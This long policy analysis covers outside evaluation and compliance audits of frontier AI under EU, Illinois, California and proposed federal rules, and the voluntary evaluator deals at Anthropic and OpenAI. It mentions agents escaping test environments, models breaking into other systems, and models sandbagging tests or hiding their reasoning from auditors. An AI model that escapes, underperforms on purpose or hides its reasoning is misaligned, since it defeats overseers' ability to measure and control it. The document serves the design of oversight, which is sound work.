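Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, partly through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The article doesn't require outside testers, but Appendix 3.5 of the Code (Samwald and colleagues) requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security.

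The outside tests are part of the full risk assessment that a signatory completes before release. The signatory has to repeat the assessment if it later has reason to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Its report to the AI Office includes any available reports from the outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none.

The outside evaluators measure the model, but the Code doesn't ask them to check whether the signatory followed its own safety framework, so their work is an evaluation and not an audit. The signatory checks that itself, at least once every 12 months after release. A signatory could therefore do well in the outside tests while ignoring its own rule that a senior officer must approve each release.

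One exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable. The developer must also know the earlier model well, which the Code assumes for a company's own models, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

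- The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The model scores no higher than the earlier one on quick, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- Nothing else that the developer knows about the model's design, abilities or safeguards would materially raise the risk.

The exemption applies to each risk separately. Suppose a developer released a large model in the spring, after outside evaluators had tested it for all four compulsory risks. In the autumn, the developer wants to release a smaller, cheaper model with a realistic voice and extra training in programming. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means a more dangerous ability.

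| Risk | Large model | Small model | Relevant change | Outside tests needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear** | 64% | 59% | None | No |
| **Loss of control** | 41% | 41% | None | No |
| **Cyber offence** | 52% | 60% | Extra training in programming | Yes |
| **Harmful manipulation** | 47% | 45% | Realistic voice | Yes |

The small model loses the exemption for cyber offence because it scores eight points higher than the large model. Its manipulation score is slightly lower, but its voice feature lets someone run a campaign of deceptive phone calls, which was not possible with the large model. Because this is a materially different way for the risk to arise, the developer needs outside evaluators for manipulation too.

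The developer then looks for qualified outside evaluators. The other exemption applies if a signatory fails to appoint one despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. In this example, a good security firm answers the call and tests the model's hacking abilities, but nobody with both expertise in persuasion and adequate information security applies to test for manipulation. The developer may release the model without outside tests for manipulation, but it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It might widen its safety margin from five points to ten, though the Code doesn't specify how much is enough.

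Searching for an evaluator takes time that a developer may not want to spend. The Code suggests that 20 business days is also long enough for most evaluations, so a call followed by an evaluation would take 40 business days, or eight weeks, plus any time needed to agree a contract. A company racing a competitor might therefore prefer that no suitable evaluator applied.

The wording leaves some room for abuse, because a company can "fail to appoint" an evaluator when good ones exist by offering low fees or a contract that no careful evaluator would sign. The AI Office would have decent grounds to object, since signatories accept that officials should read the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. But officials would first have to notice the problem, probably from the developer's own account of its search.

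The exemption for similar models also has a gap, because a model released before July 2025 can serve as the safe comparison even if no outsider ever tested it. This matters less for the most advanced models, which usually score well above anything from that time, but it could still exempt a weaker model above the EU's compute threshold.

Breaking the Code is not an offence in itself, but the Commission could treat a missing evaluation as a sign that the developer had breached Article 55, then investigate and fine the developer under the Act.

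### What a non-signatory must show

Meta and other developers that refused to sign the Code have to show "alternative adequate means" of complying with Article 55. Since the article doesn't mention outsiders, Meta could argue that its own staff's tests are enough. The Code's preamble gives this argument some support by saying that developers may reach equal or better safety by other methods.

The Commission could reply that developers must evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, and that outside testing is now one of those methods because most leading developers have agreed to it. Officials seem to think outside testing matters, since they asked about outside evaluators' access in their first requests for information. Without a decision from the Commission or a court, a non-signatory can't be sure that internal tests will satisfy the law. It would have a stronger case if it could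 give officials complete test records and let them repeat the most important tests.

### What an Illinois auditor checks

Governor JB Pritzker signed the first American law requiring annual outside audits of frontier developers on 6 July 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes the duty as its headline suggests, but the statute is narrower. The text from the Illinois General Assembly requires an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10 of the act. Under that section, a large developer must:

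- publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year;
- publish a report with each new model that summarizes its risk assessments;
- send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out the framework. The audit therefore tests whether a developer did what the law and its own framework require, not whether the model is safe.

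Suppose a developer sets its danger threshold at 95%, its model scores 94% and a senior officer signs every form that the framework requires. The auditor could find full compliance, even if most biologists thought the model dangerous. If a form were missing, the report would have to describe and explain the deviation.

The audit comes closest to assessing the model itself when it checks the ban on misleading statements. If the developer tells the public that its model gives novices no meaningful help with a biological weapon, but its files contain a harder test that shows the opposite, an auditor checking compliance with section 10 should report the discrepancy. The ban exempts statements that were honest and reasonable mistakes.

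The framework must also describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and test its safeguards. The law doesn't specify how much outside testing is enough, but if a company promises some, an auditor can check that it happened.

The first audit results may take a while. The duties to follow a framework and to hire an auditor both start on 1 January 2028, and the act sets no deadline for the first report. An auditor who starts that month will have little conduct under the Illinois law to examine. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the late start gives auditors about a year and a half to build expertise. The law firm Skadden, in its summary on Mondaq, suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins.

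State officials may never see the whole report. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials who ask for access are also entitled only to a redacted version. The developer may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and has to justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, although its audit provisions never entitle the state to one. The attorney general could probably demand the full report in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue, and the most revealing passages may have been redacted.

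A bad report brings no automatic penalty. The attorney general has to sue for one, and can do so if a developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the audit duty covers. For companies of this size, embarrassment may be the stronger deterrent. The audit provisions don't let the auditor or the state stop a release.

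### California regulates auditors but doesn't require audits

California came close to requiring audits before Illinois did. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year starting in January 2026. According to the California Legislature's summary, the attorney general could have seen the unredacted report on request, which Illinois officials can't do.

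SB 1047 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, and the audit would have covered compliance with that rule. "Unreasonable" is vague, but the auditor would have had a legal standard that the developer had not written.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it would curtail innovation, the news organization CalMatters reported. He then formed a group of experts, who still recommended independent outside evaluation of advanced models. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, calls for developers to describe their use of outside evaluators but doesn't require an audit. According to MultiState, advocates had pushed for audits in California and New York without success.

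In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, neither of which requires developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying private "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

A developer might still want an audit for protection in court. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let a developer use certification as a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The governor's summary of the final law in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) mentions a framework for assessing safety and risk but doesn't mention this defence.

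Even without a special rule, a clean audit could help a developer persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care. If the developer ignored an auditor's warning, that warning could help the plaintiff just as much. This gives careful developers a reason to volunteer for an audit and careless ones a reason to avoid creating evidence against themselves.

Newsom went further on 18 September, after the summer's escapes from testing. His Executive Order N-9-26 revived some ideas from the bill he had vetoed, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order directed state officials to publish the criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and to finish the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

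In the order, Newsom also asked for advice by 16 November on new legal duties. One proposal would place a verification organization inside each frontier developer's laboratories to carry out regular audits, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Another would have outsiders verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers already file.

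On 18 November, Newsom published recommendations from his four experts, who want the state to set baseline safety standards for all AI companies. Developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, Random Lengths News reports. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the group would also have the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise, and consider assigning auditors to developers.

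Testing during development would fill a gap in Illinois's approach, because an annual audit may reach a model months after its release, when the company has already replaced it. Escapes like this year's happened while developers were still testing their models, so an annual audit would review them long after anyone could have prevented them.

These are still proposals. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised quick action on incident reporting and the state's power to shut models down, but he doesn't mention audits in the statement CalMatters quotes. Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation but didn't commit to the details.

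### The two checks in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, distinguishes an annual "audit" from an "assessment." The audit checks whether a developer complied with its own framework, and the assessment evaluates whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are adequate. Illinois's law does not clearly separate these two questions.

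A developer of models above 10²⁶ operations would need a federal audit if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover some companies that Illinois's law does not. For example, a start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over those three years would need a federal audit, although its revenue is far below Illinois's threshold of $500 million a year.

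Only "very large" developers would also need the assessment. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. The organization would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and a new under secretary for AI security would license it only after finding its whole plan adequate.

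The department would have to revoke the licence if models that the organization had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. The organization could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out, so assessors would have a strong reason to record problems in writing.

The bill also defines "adequate", which no American frontier law has done. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose analysts expect a model to save 100 lives a year through better medicine, and put the yearly chance that it contributes to an attack killing 50,000 people at 1 in 1,000. That risk averages 50 deaths a year, so the safeguards are adequate if each life counts equally. The same risk is at least five times too high under the British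 guideline for major industrial accidents, which is 1 in 5,000 a year.

This kind of test sets no upper limit on risk, and a developer could meet it by making optimistic claims about future medicines. The people who benefit from the medicines may also not be the people the attack would kill. But the bill does at least specify what the assessor has to decide, and it doesn't leave the decision to the developer.

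Penalties under the FRONTIER Act would be much heavier than in Illinois. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists a maximum of $1 million per violation per day for breaking the transparency and reporting rules, which include the audit. A company that hired its auditor 30 days late could owe $30 million.

OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for outside audits but hasn't endorsed the rest. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had never before backed a federal mandate for third parties to assess developers' work. The article says the audits would check whether safeguards are sufficient, so OpenAI seems to accept the more demanding of the two checks. It may also want one federal audit instead of several state ones.

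### The bill's chances in the new Congress

Audits are among the less disputed parts of the bill. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that both the large developers and safety advocates support third-party auditing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December, but by late November Trahan was revising the bill and had not released the new text.

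The main obstacle is the bill's effect on state law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the longer draft that the bill came from was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law. Trahan's revision would let stronger state rules survive and allow federal officials to order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

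A bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Rebecca Kern, a journalist at the Capitol Forum, told Broadband Breakfast that Democrats could push for stronger safeguards instead of accepting concessions made in the old Congress. That makes a demanding audit rule more likely to reach the president.

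The federal bill would give developers a year after enactment to hire their first auditor. If it were enacted in June 2027, the deadline would be June 2028, after Illinois's audit requirement takes effect. The Illinois act lets developers comply through a federal law that requires substantially equivalent or stricter audits. The White House Accord probably wouldn't qualify, since it doesn't legally require anything.

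### Does it help to audit a company against its own rules?

Scott Wisor's objection to Illinois's audit, that a company with reckless rules can pass by following them, also applies to the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit. Penalties for broken promises could make the rules worse. A developer that promises ten outside tests and completes nine has broken its framework, but it would have complied if it had promised only one. A competent lawyer would advise that developer to promise less next year. Illinois's law allows this, provided the company publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. Developers do withdraw promises that have become burdensome, as Anthropic did with its pledge to stop training. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the negotiations over Illinois's bill.

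Defenders of compliance audits can answer that following the rules is a large part of safety. The law firm Cooley (2026) says Illinois's law moves from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to demonstrate that their processes work as intended. The difference matters because a company's framework can describe excellent monitoring that the company hasn't switched on. An auditor could find this failure by comparing the promised monitoring with the actual logs, without judging how much risk is acceptable.

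Audits also make published promises more useful to people outside the company. Anyone can read two frameworks and see which is stricter, but checking whether a company follows its own rules requires access to its records. Without that check, a developer with strict rules gets the same credit whether or not it follows them.

Compliance audits can also start sooner. TechNet's complaint about subjective judgements is fair when an auditor has to decide whether a model is safe enough, but it applies much less to checking whether an officer signed an approval or a promised test took place.

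The objection is right about what a clean report means, but that is a better reason to add a second check than to drop the first. The pressure on companies to promise less is a real problem, and publicity alone probably won't stop it, so a public body has to set a minimum standard for all frameworks. California's experts recommend such standards, and the FRONTIER Act would have the under secretary issue minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment. Those requirements would need to specify actual thresholds and safeguards. If they only list topics for a framework to cover, as Illinois's law does, a company could meet them with a weak policy that covers every topic.

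Adequacy is hard to judge because nobody can yet measure a model's catastrophic risk reliably. Under the FRONTIER Act, each verification organization would propose its own methods, so two of them could reach opposite conclusions about similar models. The under secretary could reduce such disagreements by requiring every organization to run a few common tests alongside its own.

Even if Congress does nothing, from 2028 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI will probably need both an outside evaluator to test their models under the EU Code and an outside auditor to check their conduct under Illinois law. The Illinois auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and should use it to ask for the evaluator's full report. If the evaluator found a danger that the developer's public risk summary leaves out, the auditor would have evidence of a misleading statement.

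## What do companies' voluntary promises of outside auditing commit them to?

The White House Accord commits six companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but each company can choose the auditor, limit the work and keep the report secret. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more in their own announcements. Their agreements with evaluators give outsiders very different rights.

### The wording of the Accord

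The Accord's single page of text describes four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal quotes in full:

1. **Internal controls:** the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. **An internal team:** employees check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator:** an independent organization also assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
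4. **A board committee:** independent directors receive reports from the internal and outside teams and ensure that the company fixes the problems.

Suppose a company has a program that alerts staff when an AI agent tries to leave its test environment. The internal team stages 50 escape attempts, and the program catches 45. The outside auditor stages 50 different ones, and the program catches only 30. The board committee sees both results and tells managers to improve the program.

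That would be a useful check, especially after the summer's escapes. But the auditor would assess whether the controls work "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If the company designed the program to monitor only its largest model, the auditor could report that the program works as intended even though nobody is monitoring the other models.

A company could also keep its promise just by hiring a small firm for a week to test one monitoring program and send the board a confidential report. The National Law Review points out that the Accord sets no testing methods or reporting requirements, and doesn't specify what the board committee must do about a serious problem. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards, so the companies would write the missing rules themselves.

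At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026, and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board is weaker, since each company "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance with the Accord, according to CNA (2026). CNA mentions no promise to publish the auditor's contract or the internal standards, so the public may have to take a company's word that it has met these deadlines.

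### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its own arrangements on 15 October. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators are to see that information and publish their conclusions. How much they see and who controls publication depend on their tier:

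| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it | SecureBio |
| **Second** | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named at launch |
| **Third** | Similar to that of an employee | Similar to the second tier | METR |

METR has six people in the third tier, who get company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, CNA reports. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or safety practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what Anthropic removed.

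The limit on architecture details could matter because a change in architecture could make models technically harder to monitor, and the European Commission has asked developers about reports that this is happening with new models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the redactions as covering only "certain" architecture details, so METR's ability to explain such a problem would depend on which details Anthropic redacts.

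Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing permanent inspectors in large banks. The working conditions are similar, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while a bank inspector works for a public authority and the bank can't end the inspection.

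SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has much weaker rights. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. This trial period is a poor reason for a veto over the whole report, though it is a sensible way to decide who may handle dangerous biological details, since narrow redactions would protect them. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

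In September Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, one whose staff work inside the company. Anthropic had not yet settled what Faculty could see or report. The planned work includes adversarial testing and checking whether models behave as intended. In October Anthropic said all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, but CNA doesn't report whether those limits apply to Faculty.

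### OpenAI's four assessments

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Ten days later the company published principles for the evaluators' work. They cover safety cases, which are structured arguments that a company is managing the risks of an activity adequately. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to examine whether the evidence for a safety case holds up and whether staff followed its conditions, the second of which is close to an audit.

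The assessments that OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower:

- **Apollo Research**, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has a team of six for four months. It will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would detect this.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two agreeing its scope.
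- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The two intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These arrangements do not give assessors employee-like access, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this of its own terms. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak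 to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi finds it plausible that the programme meets those commitments, but objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Both points seem right. Apollo's work and METR's proposed monitoring assessment test whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect bad behaviour, which fits the Accord's third layer. The agreements can therefore satisfy the Accord while falling well short of what Altman promised.

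The publication terms also differ, which could affect what the public learns. Suppose an employee tells an evaluator that colleagues ran a harder test of a model and left out the bad result. At Anthropic, METR could publish this unless it fell into a narrow category for redaction. At OpenAI, Apollo couldn't publish it unless the company formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

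Transluce couldn't publish the result if OpenAI used the model only internally. But its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, which should help readers judge how much the review could have missed.

Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, has already complained that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

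### The other signatories

Google and Meta have some experience with outside assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, in which both companies took part along with Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo Research tested Meta's Muse Spark model for the company in May, according to its *Scheming research*. Both assessments took place before the Accord, so they don't show what either company has arranged since.

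METR doesn't name xAI or Nvidia among its past partners for such assessments, though either could use a different evaluator. All signatories still have until the end of December to hire an auditor.

### What became of the promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and others promised the Biden White House that they would have outsiders test their models' security. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish safety frameworks and to consider outside evaluations where appropriate. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* recounts that METR described its first tests for Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites a review that found some progress on adversarial testing by 2024, but less on public reporting. Outside tests later became more common, but they were often short. METR had three weeks for GPT-5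 in 2025, and SecureBio had eight days for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. These were different kinds of test, so the figures don't prove that access was shrinking. However, neither pledge guaranteed testers a minimum amount of time.

### When does a promise bind a company?

A contract with an evaluator is legally binding, but usually only the two parties can enforce it. If OpenAI gave Transluce three weeks instead of six, Transluce could complain to executives and the board committee, and perhaps sue. Contracts restrict evaluators too, and Reuters saw one that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

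Securities and consumer law mostly deal with false statements rather than broken promises. In the United States, investors can sue a company over a false statement that matters to its share price, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims to consumers. A company that says "We plan to hire an auditor" is hard to challenge unless it never meant to hire one, but saying "Independent auditors have verified our controls" is riskier if the auditors tested only one control out of ten. A signatory therefore takes on more legal risk by advertising a clean audit than by signing the Accord, whose vague terms are hard to break.

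A company can make its promise more binding by writing it into its safety framework, because California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If Anthropic's framework guaranteed METR the right to publish without approval, and Anthropic then blocked a report, the state could accuse it of breaking the law. Anthropic could change the framework first, but it would have to do so publicly.

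Otherwise, enforcement depends on reputation, which works best when the promise is specific. Critics could compare Altman's phrase "employee-like access" with Apollo's list of approved staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) made much the same comparison the day after the announcement. The Accord's wording would not have supported that criticism. Rivalry can also help. Altman, for example, made his pledge in response to a similar one from Anthropic.

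But a company can choose to accept the embarrassment. In September, Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision worried British officials, but they had no legal power to require the test.

### Do voluntary schemes lead to laws or replace them?

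Safety frameworks are the best evidence that voluntary practice can lead to law. Developers first published them by choice, and California, New York and Illinois then required them of large companies. The Accord anticipates something similar for audits, saying it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June, also counts voluntary commitments among the building blocks of a federal system.

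Trial arrangements can also answer practical questions before legislators write the rules. Apollo's work may show whether evaluators can confirm what employees tell them informally and how much redaction weakens a report. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and a statute could later require every auditor to do the same.

Critics can reply that a voluntary scheme gives politicians an excuse not to legislate. Trump said after signing the Accord that AI firms should police themselves, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Kumari writes in *US AI accord* that he described the agreement as "almost like a constitution". A company that has hired an auditor can tell Congress that it has already solved the problem. Even a law that copied the Accord would let developers choose their auditors and keep the reports secret.

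Legislators also can't learn much from arrangements that aren't public. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the separate federal framework for reviewing frontier models. Legislators would have the same difficulty with secret audit reports under the Accord.

So far the Accord hasn't stopped legislators from working on audits. California's experts recommended mandatory outside testing seven weeks after the companies signed it, and Trahan kept revising her federal bill. Illinois had passed its audit law before the Accord existed, which shows that legislators don't need to wait for companies. The risk of delay is greatest in Washington, where a president who favours self-policing can veto a bill.

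If Congress models a law on voluntary practice, METR's terms at Anthropic are a better starting point than the Accord. The law could give every auditor the right to publish without the company's approval and to dispute redactions in public. It could also require each audit to check whether the developer follows its own safety rules, which none of OpenAI's four assessments does.

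## What access does an auditor need?

An auditor needs enough access to find out whether a developer's claim is false, so the access needed depends on the claim. A customer's access is enough to check that a chatbot refuses certain questions. Checking the claim "this model cannot materially help make a biological weapon" requires much more access, because the auditor has to look for hidden abilities, badly designed tests and possibly dishonesty.

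### What each kind of access adds

Suppose an auditor asks a model 200 questions about dangerous biology through its public interface, and the model refuses them all. This shows that the safeguards block these questions as worded, but the model may still know the answers.

The developer then provides the version with the fewest safeguards, which gets 150 of the 200 questions right. The model contains much of the relevant knowledge, so the claim depends on the safeguards. Without this version, the auditor might have concluded that the model would stay harmless even if a user got around its filters or a thief copied it.

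If this version had answered only 60 questions correctly, it might have reached the limit of its ability or held back on purpose. Reasoning traces, the text that many models write while working out an answer, can help the auditor tell which. The model might write in its trace that the questions look like a safety test and that a low score would be wise. An auditor who couldn't see the trace would mistake this deliberate failure for inability.

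More realistic tests make this less likely. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built test settings that models couldn't reliably distinguish from real use, though later models may be better at spotting them.

A model may also leave its real reasons out of the trace. An auditor can look for signs of this in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. With the weights, the auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a suppressed ability appears. Without access to activations or weights, the auditor could mistake a harmless-looking trace for an honest one. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model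 did not. The result doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more.

Training records can help an auditor judge whether a model's reasoning traces are trustworthy. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had accidentally trained models on their own reasoning traces in a fraction of runs. The company tries to avoid this because such training may teach a model to hide its reasoning. Without the training records, an auditor could treat such a model's traces as reliable evidence.

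Internal documents let an auditor check a developer's own test results. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, mention that OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. An auditor with only a statement like that might conclude that the internal tests were sound, even if the full reports would show that staff had barely tried to bring out the model's abilities.

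Interviews can show whether people follow the written procedure. A form may record that a senior officer approved a release, while colleagues say the officer signed it without reading it because the release date was already fixed. An auditor who saw only the form would conclude that the officer had made a real decision. When METR agreed to investigate the cases in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems, Anthropic let its employees share confidential information with METR, initially for eight weeks.

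### Can more testing replace deeper access?

Developers often resist deep access, so it would be convenient if auditors could make up for it with more questions or more computing power. Goyal and colleagues measured how far this works by training small neural networks to act as auditors and varying what each one could use. They tried three tasks:

- **Unequal treatment:** the auditor estimated how differently small classifiers treated two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditor network helped more than access to the classifiers' internals.
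- **Faked evidence:** the auditor had to notice when a developer passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Access to the internals was decisive.
- **Lies:** the auditor had to detect lies by four large language models. A first look inside the model made most of the difference, and deeper access added little.

These artificial auditors learned from examples researchers had already labelled. An auditor of a new frontier model may have no confirmed lies to learn from, so the exact trade-offs may not apply.

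Asking a model more questions reduces random error but can't correct a bias that affects every answer. Suppose a model recognizes tests and fails them on purpose, but slips up an average of once in 100 questions. With about 300 questions, an auditor has a 95% chance of seeing at least one slip. If the model never slips up, asking more questions won't help.

Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can replace another. Their doubt seems too strong when an auditor is measuring something ordinary, such as unequal treatment, but right when the auditor is looking for a hidden ability to help with weapons.

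### The Code's terms

The EU Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. It also bars signatories from storing evaluators' inputs without permission. An evaluator cannot easily check that a company complies, but the Commission can order a developer to switch off its logs.

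"Adequate" leaves a lot open. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which they match to three standards in the Code:

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard in the Code** | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |
| **Model** | Queries, reasoning traces, versions from different stages of training, a version without safety training, filters on or off | Also further training on the evaluator's data, and the probabilities behind the model's choice of words | Also activations and full access to the filters |
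| **Information** | Topics in the training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model, how well safeguards perform | Also how the developer ran its own tests | Also the detailed contents of the training data, and full internal test reports |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **Suitable for** | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Models whose release depends on the result |

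This is the researchers' own reading of the Code, and the AI Office could disagree. The researchers think developers could provide Level 2 now, but many evaluators haven't had enough time even for Level 1. According to a list by miclchen, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 a year earlier. Miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and spot-checked it. It includes only models with published testing times, so it doesn't show what is typical.

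Evaluators with only a few days can run tests they already have, but they usually don't have time to design new ones for an unfamiliar model or repeat a test that went wrong.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Charnock and colleagues' levels are about testing models, so they leave out staff interviews and most records of how managers made decisions. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that cover the whole company. Each AAL includes the access given at lower levels and requires the auditor to take less on trust.

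The table applies them to the claim about biological weapons. The conclusions are invented, and assume that the auditor found nothing wrong.

| Level | Time | What the auditor examines | What the auditor could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
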